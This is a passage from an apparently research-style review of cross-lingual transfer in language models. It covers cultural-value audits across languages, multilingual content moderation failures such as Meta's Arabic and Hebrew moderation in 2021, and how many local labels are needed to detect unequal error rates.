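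This result is compatible with the survey audits because an answer's cultural context can change without its values changing. A Hindi answer about saving money could mention Indian banks but give the same advice as the English answer. The classifier also had to choose one of six cultures, each matched to one of the languages, even if an answer had little cultural content. Jain and Chopra did not compare the answers with surveys, so their study shows that language changes an answer's setting but does not establish whether the advice fits local norms.

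They also found that answers in Hebrew, Hindi and Swahili were of lower quality. To check whether the model that graded them was biased against Hindi, they translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher. So a user who switches to Hindi may get an answer that is more Indian but lower in quality.

### Whether related languages get similar answers

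None of these audits was designed to compare related languages with unrelated ones, and their data show little evidence that relatedness matters. In the 11-language audit, the models' answers in Chinese matched Germans' views slightly better (0.81) than their answers in German did (0.76). The models' default answers are so similar across languages that they would hide most effects of language family.

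The models' answers about a culture may reflect its region more than its language. When the team asked in English for an Arab perspective, the answers matched survey results from Iran (0.67) and Turkey (0.62) better than those from Egypt (0.48). Arabic, Persian and Turkish belong to different language families, but people in the three countries gave fairly similar survey answers. The comparison is imperfect because in Egypt the survey left out four of the questions about sex and sexuality.

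An audit of stereotypes also found no clear grouping by family. Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, collected 12,000 Reddit posts in English, French, German and Spanish that contained stereotypes about gender, race or religion. Six models had to fill a blank in each post with one of two groups, such as Christians or Muslims, ten times. The score for a post is

B = 2|X − 5| / 10

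where X is the number of times the model chose the stereotyped option. The score is 0 for an even split and 1 if the model always makes the same choice. Always choosing against the stereotype also scores 1, so B measures how one-sided the choices are and not how prejudiced they are. Random choices would average about 0.25.

English had the lowest average (0.250) and German the highest (0.319), although both are Germanic languages. French (0.284) and Spanish (0.315) were in between. Sun does not attribute these gaps to language, because each language had different posts and the gaps could come from their topics or wording.

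### Where the values came from

An audit measures the combined result of everything a developer did to a model. For example, Turks rate the justifiability of divorce at 4.4 on average, while the models in the 11-language audit averaged 5.8 when answering for Turkey. There are at least three possible reasons:

- **Turkish text.** People who write online in Turkish may be more accepting of divorce than the average Turk.
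- **Text in other languages.** The model may have learned views of divorce mainly from English and applied them in Turkish.
- **Preference training.** Raters or company guidelines may have rewarded tolerant or neutral answers.

All three would raise the score, and the audit cannot show how much each contributed. *LLMs and Cultural Values* suggests that unbalanced training data is probably the main cause of the models' secular and liberal tilt, and that developers may deliberately steer models towards inoffensive answers.

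Meta officially fine-tuned the tested version of Llama for only four of the audit's eleven languages: English, German, Hindi and Portuguese. Yet Llama matched the Netherlands and Japan much better than India and Brazil, so the choice of fine-tuning languages cannot be the whole explanation. The similarity between Chinese and American models makes it less likely that American raters are solely responsible, but the companies may have used similar web text or had similar ideas about safe answers.

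Later training can change how a model performs in each language. Jain and Chopra tested two models that different companies had built from the same Mistral model. Sarvam-M gave its better answers in English and Hindi, and Magistral in Chinese, English and Portuguese. This finding is about the quality of the answers, not the values they express. Auditing the same model before and after preference training would help isolate the third cause. Separating the first two would require training models on different mixtures of text, which researchers have so far done mostly with small models.

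### Whether survey answers predict behaviour

More fundamentally, a model's survey answers may reveal little about how it treats users. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* itself warns against generalising from survey answers to wider use.

Didenko and colleagues review several studies that support this objection. In one, Meyer and others gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. Such questionnaires often include opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agree with one kind tend to disagree with the other, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. Models that agreed with one kind tended to agree with the other too, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.81. Habits such as agreeing with everything accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's.

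Other studies compared models' stated values with their behaviour more directly. One found almost no correlation (a median of 0.04 across 14 model configurations) between a model's answers to a values questionnaire and what it wrote about concrete situations. Another found correlations below 0.3 between stated values and choices in a donation task.

Scenarios do not fully solve the problem. In Didenko and colleagues' own test, models made secular or freedom-favouring choices 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, but only 57% of the time when acting on a user's behalf. This gap is three times as large as the biggest change between English and Russian, though part of it may be due to the two roles having different scenarios.

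However, Moore and others found that larger models were fairly consistent across rewordings, translations and open-ended versions of a question, though less so on controversial topics. Models also rate religion as much more important for Egypt than for Japan, which they would not do if their survey answers were pure noise. Survey audits are therefore reasonable evidence of what a model associates with a country, but weak evidence of what it will advise a user from that country to do.

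### When the language is a poor guide

A model that infers a user's culture from the language of the question can be wrong even if it knows local values well. A Hindi speaker in Toronto who asks about renting a flat needs to know about Canadian law, but Jain and Chopra's results suggest that the model may assume an Indian setting. The speaker's values may also differ from those of people in India. None of these audits tested how models treat migrants.

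Languages spoken in many countries pose a similar problem. The 11-language audit paired English with the United States, so a model that gave American answers to Nigerians writing in English would still count as a success. Sun's audit is one of the few to compare countries that share a language. The models' choices were more one-sided on Australian posts (0.279) than on Canadian ones (0.220), and on Mexican posts (0.329) than on Spanish ones (0.301). The gap between Australia and Canada was larger than that between English and French, although here too the posts were different.

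Even for the right country, a model may be wrong to reproduce the average opinion. A model that matched the Turkish average of 2.1 out of 10 would not better serve a gay teenager in Istanbul who asks in Turkish whether something is wrong with him. A developer may want the model to give realistic advice that accounts for the disapproval of many people around the teenager, without adopting their view.

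## Deployed systems: the record of content moderation across languages

Social media companies have used multilingual models to find hate speech in languages with few labels, and their moderation has served some language groups much worse than others. No public record of a deployed system isolates norms imported by a model as the cause. Investigators have mostly documented poor language coverage, confusion between dialects, too few moderators and company policy. The best-documented way that American norms reach users in other countries is through rules written by people.

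Moderation is the most useful deployed case because a single classifier may screen posts from many countries, and people can lose their posts or accounts when it makes mistakes. Outsiders can rarely test these classifiers, so much of the evidence comes from company statements, interviews and surveys.

### What companies have said about their models

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has described its use of zero-shot transfer most clearly. When Meta (then called Facebook) announced XLM-R, it noted that people wrote on Facebook in more than 160 languages, and named hate speech detection as a possible use for one model covering many of them. In 2020, Meta said it had recently deployed XLM, the predecessor of XLM-R, in its hate speech detection. That November, it partly credited XLM for a rise from 80.5% to 94.7% in a year in the share of removed hate speech that its software found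 proactively.

That percentage is a poor measure of how well the software works. If people post 1,000 hateful messages and the company removes 100, including 95 that its software found, the proactive rate is 95% even though 900 messages are still up. The rate also leaves out harmless posts that the software removed by mistake, and a single global figure can hide very poor results in a small language.

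Meta's *The shift to generalized AI to better identify violating content* called XLM-R the company's "go-to model" for flagging harmful content across languages. Meta's *Our New AI System to Help Tackle Harmful Content* (2021) introduced another shared model, Few-Shot Learner, for many kinds of violation. On a transparency page, Meta describes XLM-R as "trained in one language and then used with other languages", with no additional training data, and says this helps it identify hate speech.

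The page was still online in July 2026, but Meta last updated it in January 2022, so it may not describe the current system. It also leaves out which languages supply the labels, which rely on transfer, and when a person checks the result. Meta has since updated its Hateful Conduct policy, in January 2025, according to its human rights report for 2024 (Meta, 2025). Meta's researchers have continued to work on zero-shot detection, for example in *MuTox* (2024), which covers toxic speech in audio, but this research isn't evidence of deployment.

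Google has also promoted multilingual models for this purpose, including its Perspective API, a toxicity detector that other organisations can use.

*Lost in Translation* (2023), a report by the digital rights nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, describes how multilingual language models apply word associations learned from English to languages with less training text. This is a reason to check deployed systems for imported norms, but it does not establish that a particular company's classifier has them.

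### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

The most thorough outside study of a deployed system covers Meta's moderation during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, asked for an independent study of whether Meta had treated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which worked on the study from September 2021 to April 2022. BSR interviewed Meta staff and affected people, examined individual removals and analysed internal data on decisions by software and human reviewers.

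The BSR study found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, while Hebrew posts that broke the rules were more likely to stay up. Both kinds of error occurred in both languages. Meta's software also proactively detected potentially violating posts at a much higher rate in Arabic. BSR found no intentional bias but concluded that Meta's policies and practices had harmed Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users' freedom of expression, among other rights.

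BSR did not publish error rates, because the data Meta supplied was not reliable enough for formal disclosure. Nobody knew how many posts in each language broke the rules, so some of the difference in detection could reflect differences in what people posted.

Poor language coverage is one of the best-supported causes of uneven moderation across languages. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but no working one in Hebrew, which helps explain why it missed more Hebrew posts. Meta had already announced that it was using XLM to detect hate speech across languages, so a company can have a multilingual model and still lack a usable classifier for a particular language.

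BSR also thought that the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, and that Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who did not know the dialect. The classifiers learned from reviewers' past decisions, so they probably reproduced the reviewers' mistakes. This resembles zero-shot transfer in that labels from outside a community shape how a model treats it. But it happened within one language, and BSR did not separate posts that reviewers misunderstood from posts they understood but judged by different norms.

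Meta's shortage of reviewers in both languages made matters worse. Cases rose to as much as ten times the usual number on peak days, and the company had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the preceding weeks.

Company policy also had a large effect. Meta's rules on dangerous organisations draw on American lists of terrorist groups, which focus disproportionately on people and groups that identify as Muslim. Because Hamas governed Gaza and the rules made no exception for praising it as a government, Palestinians could not share some kinds of political content that Israelis could. Breaking these rules also carried especially heavy penalties.

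Instagram and Facebook users had posted extensively about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, under the hashtag #AlAqsa, which Meta then mistakenly hid from search results. A worker for one of Meta's contractors had added the hashtag to a block list while copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. An observer could easily have blamed a model for this human decision, because a classifier that had learned to associate Arabic religious terms with terrorism might have hidden the hashtag too.

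Meta's rule on *shaheed*, often translated as "martyr", is a clearer case of a rule that ignored how people use a word. Meta treated the word as a violation whenever it referred to someone on its list of dangerous individuals, even in news reports or condemnations. According to the Oversight Board, this led to unfair removals for millions of users, especially in Arabic-speaking and Muslim communities. The problem came from the written policy, so software that enforced it perfectly would still have removed the posts. Meta agreed to carry out five of the board's seven recommendations fully and the other two in part.

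### What Meta changed

BSR made 21 recommendations. In September 2022, Meta committed to ten in full and four in part, said it would assess six more, and declined one. It also said that publishing its response did not mean it accepted BSR's findings.

Meta launched a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech. For Arabic, it studied whether to build classifiers for individual dialects, then decided to add software that identifies a post's dialect (Meta, 2023). SMEX, a digital rights group, notes that Meta tested such a system during the conflict in Sudan. In November 2024, Meta began sending posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect used.

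Meta (2024) also reported narrowing its rules on dangerous organisations. It replaced its ban on "praise" with one on "glorification", allowed more political discussion, and stopped penalising accounts for some unclear references.

In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented, including four it had completed by September 2022. It said it expected dialect routing to reduce errors but gave no error rates from before and after the change, which would have helped show how much dialect confusion had mattered. It also dropped a proposal to track how much hate speech targets each protected group, citing limited resources and other priorities. Without that tracking, it is hard to tell whether the system protects some groups less than others.

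Critics dispute how much has improved. According to the Middle East Institute, Meta admitted internally soon after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 that it had not been using the Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments, for lack of data. In its 2024 statement *Israel and Palestine*, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 said that Meta still removed too much content about Palestine and left up too much inflammatory speech in Hebrew. If the report about Instagram is right, a lack of Hebrew data was still limiting the system more than two years after the events BSR examined.

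### Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua

The Center for Democracy & Technology examined moderation in four languages or language groups with little labelled data. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025), in *Content Moderation in the Global South*, compared the results, which draw on interviews, focus groups and a survey of 562 frequent social media users in ten countries. The table gives the share of respondents who said a platform had removed or restricted their content, along with the main problems in each case:

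| Language | Countries | Removed or restricted (%) | Best-documented problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | India, Sri Lanka | 57.8 | Global rules, reliance on machine translation |
| Quechua | Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru | 42.2 | Few moderators, rules translated from Spanish |
| Maghrebi Arabic | Algeria, Morocco, Tunisia | 41.4 | Dialect confusion, unsuitable training data |
| Kiswahili | Kenya, Tanzania | 22.4 | Kenyan moderators reviewing other countries' posts |

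The percentages can't be treated as error rates because they are self-reported, some of the posts may have broken the rules, and many respondents also post in other languages. The interviews are more useful for finding causes, although moderators may not know how the software reached its decisions.

For *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, Elswah (2024) interviewed 14 people, including six current or former moderators and six people who had worked on policy, safety or research at large platforms. Companies assigned moderators posts from anywhere in the Arab world, although the dialects differ considerably. The word *qar'a*, for example, means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. Researchers said that people who did not speak Maghrebi dialects had labelled some of the training data, and that classifiers worked better in Modern Standard Arabic.

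Some of the content creators in this study noticed that Instagram instantly hid comments containing *Allah Akbar* ("God is the greatest"), which Arabic speakers use in prayer and to express joy. Of these cases, this one perhaps comes closest to a model importing a norm, since text in Western languages often links the phrase with terrorism. A researcher at a social media company suggested that nobody involved in the training knew better. But Elswah did not have access to the system, and a block list like the one that caught #AlAqsa could also have hidden the comments.

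For its Kiswahili study, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) surveyed 143 users and conducted 23 interviews. Contractors mostly hired moderators in Kenya, partly to avoid dealing with visas, so few Tanzanians reviewed Tanzanian posts. Some moderators also had to review English posts from Britain, Canada and the United States. JamiiForums, a smaller platform based in Tanzania, instead assigns people to moderate posts according to each country's context. Its users seemed more satisfied, but it has only about three million.

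Tamil presents a different technical problem. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media* (2025) reports that people mix it with other languages and write it in other scripts, sometimes to evade moderation. Some moderators received posts machine-translated into English without being told the original language. Even moderators who shared the writer's norms could easily have missed an insult that the translation softened.

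Tamil users also said that platforms ignored harassment based on caste because American policies did not list caste as a protected characteristic. If so, one country's categories left people in another unprotected. Meta's hate speech rules do list caste, however, so any failure there would more likely be a failure to enforce them.

*Moderating Quechua Content on Social Media* (Thakur, 2025) provides the best evidence of norms crossing languages. Quechua is a group of Indigenous languages whose varieties can differ greatly. Former moderators said they had to apply rules translated from English to Spanish and then to Quechua. Some of the offensive terms in the rules were irrelevant in Quechua, while some harmful Quechua terms had no Spanish equivalent and so broke no written rule. Moderators who recognised the harm had little power to change the policy.

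This looks much like the failure that theory predicts for a transferred classifier, but people received the norms through translated instructions. The record does not show whether a multilingual classifier made the same mistakes. Some users deliberately posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because platforms often left Quechua posts unmoderated, which suggests that a lack of moderation was a bigger problem than a classifier with the wrong norms. In a separate analysis of comments about Quechua women influencers on TikTok and YouTube, Thakur concluded that both human and automated moderation had failed to protect them equitably.

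Company representatives told the centre's researchers that good tools for these languages were expensive and difficult to build because training data was scarce. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha interviewed 22 AI experts who work on the same four languages. They argue that scarcity is only part of the explanation, because companies also control access to the data that researchers need and invest little in these languages.

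### Global rules and local rules

Meta, X and YouTube apply broadly the same rules everywhere. Their representatives told Elswah and colleagues that this treats users equally, is easier to enforce, and makes it harder for governments to dictate what people may post. Uniform rules can also impose foreign standards. Moderators in the Maghreb, for instance, had to approve images they considered immodest by local norms.

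TikTok adapts more of its rules to each region. A moderator could remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from the Gulf but had to allow the same video from Tunisia. TikTok also allowed Kenyans but not Tanzanians to post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant. Moderators struggled to remember which rule applied where.

Users are not necessarily better off when a platform adapts its rules to local norms. Elswah and colleagues warn that such rules can suppress posts about women's rights or LGBTQ+ people in countries where the majority disapproves. A woman in the Gulf who posts a video to challenge a dress code would be better off under the global rule. So evidence that a platform applies foreign norms does not by itself show that it harms its users.

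### HateDay and the limits of public detectors

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often detectors are right, which interviews cannot do. It used 240,000 tweets chosen at random from those posted on 21 September 2022, with 20,000 in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where most tweets are in English. Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive but not hateful, or neutral, and the majority decided.

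On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful. This makes detection difficult, because false alarms can outnumber real cases even when the false-alarm rate is low. Out of 10,000 tweets, a detector that catches 80% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 56 hateful tweets and about 199 others.

The team measured average precision, which rewards a detector for ranking hateful tweets above all others. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about the same as the share of hateful tweets. The detectors averaged 9.4% on the random tweets, compared with 40% on existing research datasets and 87.2% on short sentences written to test them. The best detector for each sample did as follows:

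| Sample | Research datasets (%) | Random tweets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 18.7 | 10.2 |
| English | 58.9 | 10.1 |
| French | 40.1 | 37.7 |
| German | 64.3 | 19.3 |
| Indonesian | 65.5 | 11.1 |
| Portuguese | 30.9 | 14.5 |
| Spanish | 50.9 | 34.1 |
| Turkish | 31.4 | 6.5 |
| India | 61.9 | 42.9 |
| Kenya | 31.6 | 9.1 |
| Nigeria | 65.7 | 30.9 |
| United States | 58.9 | 12.3 |

Perspective was the best detector in every sample except the German and Nigerian ones, although it does not officially support Turkish. The European languages averaged 23.1% and the others 9.3%, so these tools would protect speakers of Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish less well.

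The detectors did much better on Indian tweets than on American ones, so imported American norms are not a good explanation for the overall pattern. If those norms were the main problem, the detectors should have done best on American tweets. Part of the gap may be because hate speech was more common in the Indian sample, which tends to raise average precision.

Tonneau and colleagues found two other problems. Detectors often confused offensive language with hate speech, and about a third of the 50 tweets they ranked as most hateful in each sample were offensive rather than hateful. Research datasets often covered the wrong targets. For example, political hatred was common on Twitter but rare in the datasets. Detectors did better where the targets in the datasets more closely matched those on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 samples), but the amount of labelled data had no significant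 relationship with performance.

The Nigerian result gives more reason to think that local labels helped. A classifier trained on Nigerian tweets scored 30.9%, compared with 8.6% for Perspective. But that classifier also had an advantage, because *HateDay* based its annotator instructions partly on the definition used to train it.

The study was not designed to detect differences in norms. Annotators had to follow detailed shared guidelines rather than their own sense of what was hateful, which makes the samples easier to compare but hides some of the disagreement between communities. The scores are also uncertain because hateful tweets were rare, with only 31 in the Kenyan sample.

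The team also did not test the platforms' own systems, which can use private data such as a user's history and reports from other users. With the public detectors, people would have to review at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. For English, that would mean 5.1 million tweets a day. Reviewing 1% of tweets would catch only 20% to 40% of hate speech in most samples.

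### Accuracy reports under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language. These indicators could reveal differences that are hidden in a global average, but they cannot settle most of the cases above because Arabic, Hebrew, Kiswahili, Quechua, Tamil and Turkish are not official EU languages.

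Even within Europe, figures are comparable only if platforms calculate them the same way and for the same kinds of content. A figure that combines spam with hate speech may mostly measure how well the software detects spam. Because hate speech is rare, a detector that never flagged anything would have been 99.3% accurate on the average *HateDay* sample.

An error rate based on successful appeals has a different weakness, because it leaves out mistakes that nobody successfully appeals. Suppose that in both German and Maltese, 100 of every 1,000 posts the software removes are removed by mistake. If half of the affected German speakers appeal successfully but only a tenth of the Maltese speakers do, the reported error rates will be 5% and 1%, although the true rate is 10% in both languages. The reported rates also leave out hateful posts that the software failed to remove.

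Tonneau and colleagues cite an analysis from before the Act applied, which found that platforms' transparency reports omitted detailed performance figures or presented them misleadingly. The reports would be more useful if they used standard definitions and gave separate figures for hate speech. Even then, they might not reveal imported norms, because a platform normally judges its software against its own rules rather than local users' judgements.

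## Where to avoid zero-shot transfer, and what to use instead

When a label expresses a social judgement, a developer should not let a zero-shot classifier make final decisions about people unless labels from the target community show that it works for that community. These labels usually cost little to collect. Training on two hundred local examples provides most of the benefit of training on two thousand, and testing on about four hundred can reveal a serious gap in error rates between two groups. The harder cases are languages for which nobody will pay for even that many labels, and communities whose majority opinion is unfair to a minority.

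### Four questions about a planned use

The uses that need most care are fairness-critical uses, in which a system's errors can deny people speech, services, opportunities or protection, and can fall more heavily on some groups. A developer or regulator can identify them by asking:

1. Does the label express a social judgement? It does if two people who fully understand the text could still disagree because they come from different communities.
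2. Do annotators from the target community disagree with the source labels more than they disagree with each other? If nobody has asked them, the safe assumption is yes.
3. Do the errors fall on identifiable groups, such as speakers of a dialect or members of a religion?
4. Can the people affected notice an error and have someone correct it?

If the label does not express a social judgement, an ordinary accuracy test in the target language is usually enough. If it does, the amount of disagreement indicates how often the model will be wrong, however well it processes the language. The last two questions concern how much harm those errors do, which is a matter of degree, so someone still has to decide how much is acceptable.

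| Use | Social judgement? | Can people notice and contest errors? | Zero-shot transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing, finding universal facts | Hardly | Often | Usually defensible |
| Sorting posts for human review | Yes | Partly, since reviewers may never see low-ranked posts | Defensible with random checks |
| Removing hate speech automatically | Yes | Sometimes | Avoid |
| Mental-health screening | Partly | Rarely, if the system misses them | Avoid |
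| Scoring essays or job applicants | Yes | Rarely | Avoid |
| Deciding on benefits or legal status | Yes, under national rules | Only with reasons and a right of appeal | Avoid |

Automatic removal of hate speech does badly on every question, as the five-country labelling experiment and the moderation record show.

### Mental-health screening

Some physical signs of depression may be the same everywhere. *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026) describes earlier studies in which slower speech went with more severe depression in Dutch, English and Spanish, but it warns that measures of pitch will probably fail in tonal languages, where pitch distinguishes one word from another.

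*Cross-Cultural Identification of Acoustic Voice Features for Depression* found 12 voice features, mostly unrelated to pitch, that helped identify depression in both Japanese and Vietnamese, which is tonal. A model based on them would rank a random depressed Vietnamese speaker above a random non-depressed one 91.3% of the time, compared with 91.1% for a model built for Vietnamese alone. But the researchers chose the features using recordings from both countries, so this was not zero-shot transfer.

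Transfer can fail completely without local recordings. In *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* (2026), one model trained on English labelled almost every Mandarin speaker as depressed. Language may not be the reason, though. The test had only five depressed and five healthy speakers, and the English speech was spontaneous while the Mandarin speech was more structured.

What people write about their distress probably depends more on culture. The survey *From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may learn to treat open talk about feelings as a symptom of depression, and then miss depression in cultures where people value restraint.

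Ali, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Perspectives, Divergent Models*, trained depression classifiers on standard Twitter datasets, then tested them across seven countries while keeping the language mostly the same. The 531 people in the test posted mainly in English, and about half had said on Twitter that they were depressed. The best classifier identified 90% of the depressed users in Australia, Britain and the United States, but only 48% of those in India, Nigeria, the Philippines and South Africa.

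The classifier was not very good in the richer countries either. Judging by its scores, only about 55% of the people it flagged there were depressed, compared with 67% in the other four countries. It flagged most users in the richer countries, depressed or not, so the gap partly reflects how readily it flagged people. Still, a service that offered help to everyone it flagged would reach nearly twice the share of depressed people in the richer countries as in the other four.

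Some posts from the Philippines and Nigeria also mixed English with local languages, which may explain part of the gap. Results for single countries are uncertain, since the test included only 15 depressed Nigerians. The team found people by searching for phrases such as "I am depressed", so the test left out anyone who expresses depression differently.

Chat models can also apply different standards in different languages. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B the same questions and posts in English and Chinese. Both models expressed more stigma in Chinese on most of the questionnaires, including one about the shame of seeking help. GPT-4o detected 46.6% of stigmatising conversations in English and 42.8% in Chinese. The models also underestimated the severity of depression more often in Chinese. But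 the correct answers came from the English datasets, so the study cannot show whether Chinese clinicians would have given the same ratings.

People missed by a screening tool may never learn that it assessed them, so they cannot appeal. This is a strong reason to test the tool on local patients before using it, even though the evidence of cross-lingual failure is patchy.

### Essays, job applications, benefits and legal status

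None of the transfer experiments described so far covers decisions by schools, employers or public services, so the case against transfer in those settings is less direct and relies on the nature of the labels.

Essay scores reflect what one group of teachers considers a good argument or a suitable tone. A scorer trained on English essays could give higher scores to essays that state a thesis in the first paragraph, and lower scores to students whose teachers taught them to build up to it. Similarly, a recruiter's ratings reflect how much self-promotion that recruiter finds appropriate. *From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models* warns that personality detectors trained mostly on Western populations may classify normal behaviour in collectivist cultures as extreme. That would matter to an employer using such a detector to select candidates, but the survey does not measure how often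 it happens.

Rejected applicants rarely see how the system scored other people, so they are unlikely to notice a pattern. An employer would have to look for it by comparing error rates across groups.

In decisions on benefits and legal status, the right answer also depends on national law. A model trained on one country's benefit decisions learns that country's rules about who counts as a dependant or how much savings a claimant may have. Improving the model's handling of the claimant's language would not correct this. Where officials also judge whether someone's story is credible, the labels reflect their expectations of how a truthful person talks. Someone wrongly refused can lose their income or their right to stay in a country, so these uses call for local data even without a study of how often transfer fails.

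### Where transfer is usually defensible

Transfer can be inaccurate even on tasks where communities don't disagree, such as finding the subject of a sentence or stating how much of the human body is water. *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026) trained models to classify sentences in research papers. With a small Qwen model, the F1 score averaged 0.611 when the training and test languages were the same and 0.525 when they differed. Scores for differing languages ranged from 0.355 (French to English) to 0.655 (Chinese to Indonesian). A developer would need to check the accuracy of such a tool, but its mistakes would mostly waste readers' time. The developer should also check that any facts a task relies on are universal, because some, such as emergency numbers, vary by country.

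Sorting items for human review is an intermediate case. If a classifier only decides which posts a moderator reads first, the moderator can correct its false alarms. But a moderator with time for 100 posts a day will never see an insult that the classifier ranks 5,000th. Reviewing a random sample of low-ranked posts would reveal what the classifier is missing, but only if the reviewer understands the language and the community.

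### How many local labels reveal a gap between groups

The most important safeguard is a test set that people in the target community have labelled, because a translated test set would reproduce the source community's judgements. It needs enough examples from each group to compare their error rates. For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

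Here n is the number of labelled examples per group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The value 1.96 limits the risk of finding a gap where none exists to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of the majority's harmless posts and 20% of a minority's. Then

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196

so the developer needs 196 harmless posts from each group, or 392 in total. If three people label each post and spend 30 seconds on it, the work takes about ten hours. A gap between 30% and 40% would need 353 posts per group, because error rates nearer to 50% vary more from sample to sample. The much larger gap in the hypothetical 1,000-message example, 40% against 2.5%, would show up with a few dozen.

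The developer may need more than 196 posts per group. If 5% of the final labels are wrong at random, the classifier's apparent error rates become 14% and 23%, and the developer needs about 290. Comparing five minorities with the majority also takes about 290 per group if the overall risk of a false finding is to stay at 5%. The posts should come from different writers, since the developer would learn little about a group from 196 posts by the same few people. If the minority writes only a tenth of all posts, a random sample would need nearly 2,000 posts to include 196 of theirs, so sampling each group separately takes fewer posts.

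Measuring missed hate speech takes far more labelling because hate speech is rare. If 0.7% of posts are hateful, as in *HateDay*, developers would have to label about 28,000 random posts from a group to find 196 hateful ones. They can save work by labelling posts that users reported or that contain likely insults, but then they may overlook kinds of hate speech that nobody reports or searches for.

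### Using local labels for training

Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, measured how much local training labels help. They trained a version of XLM-R on up to 2,000 local posts in five languages, with or without first training it on 20,000 English posts. The table shows the F1 score, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes:

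| Target language | 20 local labels | English, then 20 local | 200 local labels | English, then 200 local | 2,000 local labels | English, then 2,000 local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Hindi | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Italian | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Portuguese | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
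| Spanish | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

English data helped a lot when there were only 20 local labels and hardly at all when there were 2,000. Each doubling of the local labels added a roughly constant amount, about 2.5 points for Spanish after English training. Going from 1,000 labels to 2,000 therefore gained no more than going from 100 to 200, but required ten times as many new labels. Röttger and colleagues recommend labelling a small set first and checking how much it helps, partly because reading hateful posts can harm annotators.

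More local labels can make a classifier worse if they all come from one narrow source. The Arabic posts came from searches for terms about hatred between Islamic sects. On a separate test covering hatred against seven groups, the classifier trained on English and then Arabic scored 0.60 after 20 Arabic posts but 0.31 after 2,000, because by then it rarely labelled anything hateful. Developers should therefore collect posts on several topics and from several platforms.

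In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection*, Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues (2023) compared starting with English hate speech data to starting with models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The second approach worked much better than training on the few local labels alone, but it beat starting with English data only when the English posts were a poor match for the target posts.

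Chat models can benefit from even fewer examples. In *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on eight datasets of posts about depression or suicide in six languages. Putting five labelled local posts in the prompt raised the F1 scores of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2 Flash on every dataset, by 3 to 9 points. The open models sometimes got worse, and Gemma 2 fell from 0.80 to 0.63 in Portuguese. On one Arabic dataset, an older model built for Arabic scored 0.96, while the best chat model scored 0.92. Translating the posts into English and back usually lowered the scores, which is another reason to use original local text.

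We cannot tell how much of these gains came from learning local norms rather than local vocabulary or the habits of one set of annotators. Local labels may also fail to help if the text contains little to learn from. Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, reproduces results from an American study by Rai and others, which predicted depression from Facebook posts. A model trained on White users' posts had a correlation of 0.39 with depression among White users and 0.13 among Black users. Training on Black users' posts left the correlation among Black users at 0.13. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, suggests that Black users may avoid discussing mental illness on such a public site. If so, more labelling would not make Facebook posts a fair basis for screening.

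### Other sources, tests and human review

Combining several source languages can help, but adding every available language is risky. Bokaei and colleagues trained one model on hate speech in all 14 of their languages and compared it with models trained on each language alone. The F1 score rose from 90 to 95 in Spanish but fell from 80 to 64 in Persian, 78 to 62 in Malay, 79 to 66 in Bengali and 85 to 73 in Hindi. Using equal amounts of each language only partly reversed these drops.

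Smaller groups of languages that had transferred well to one another worked much better. Persian's score rose to 83 and Hindi's to 90, and no language did worse than with its own data alone. The improvement is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the team chose the groups using results on the same test sets. Every group also included training data in the target language, so the experiment did not test zero-shot transfer.

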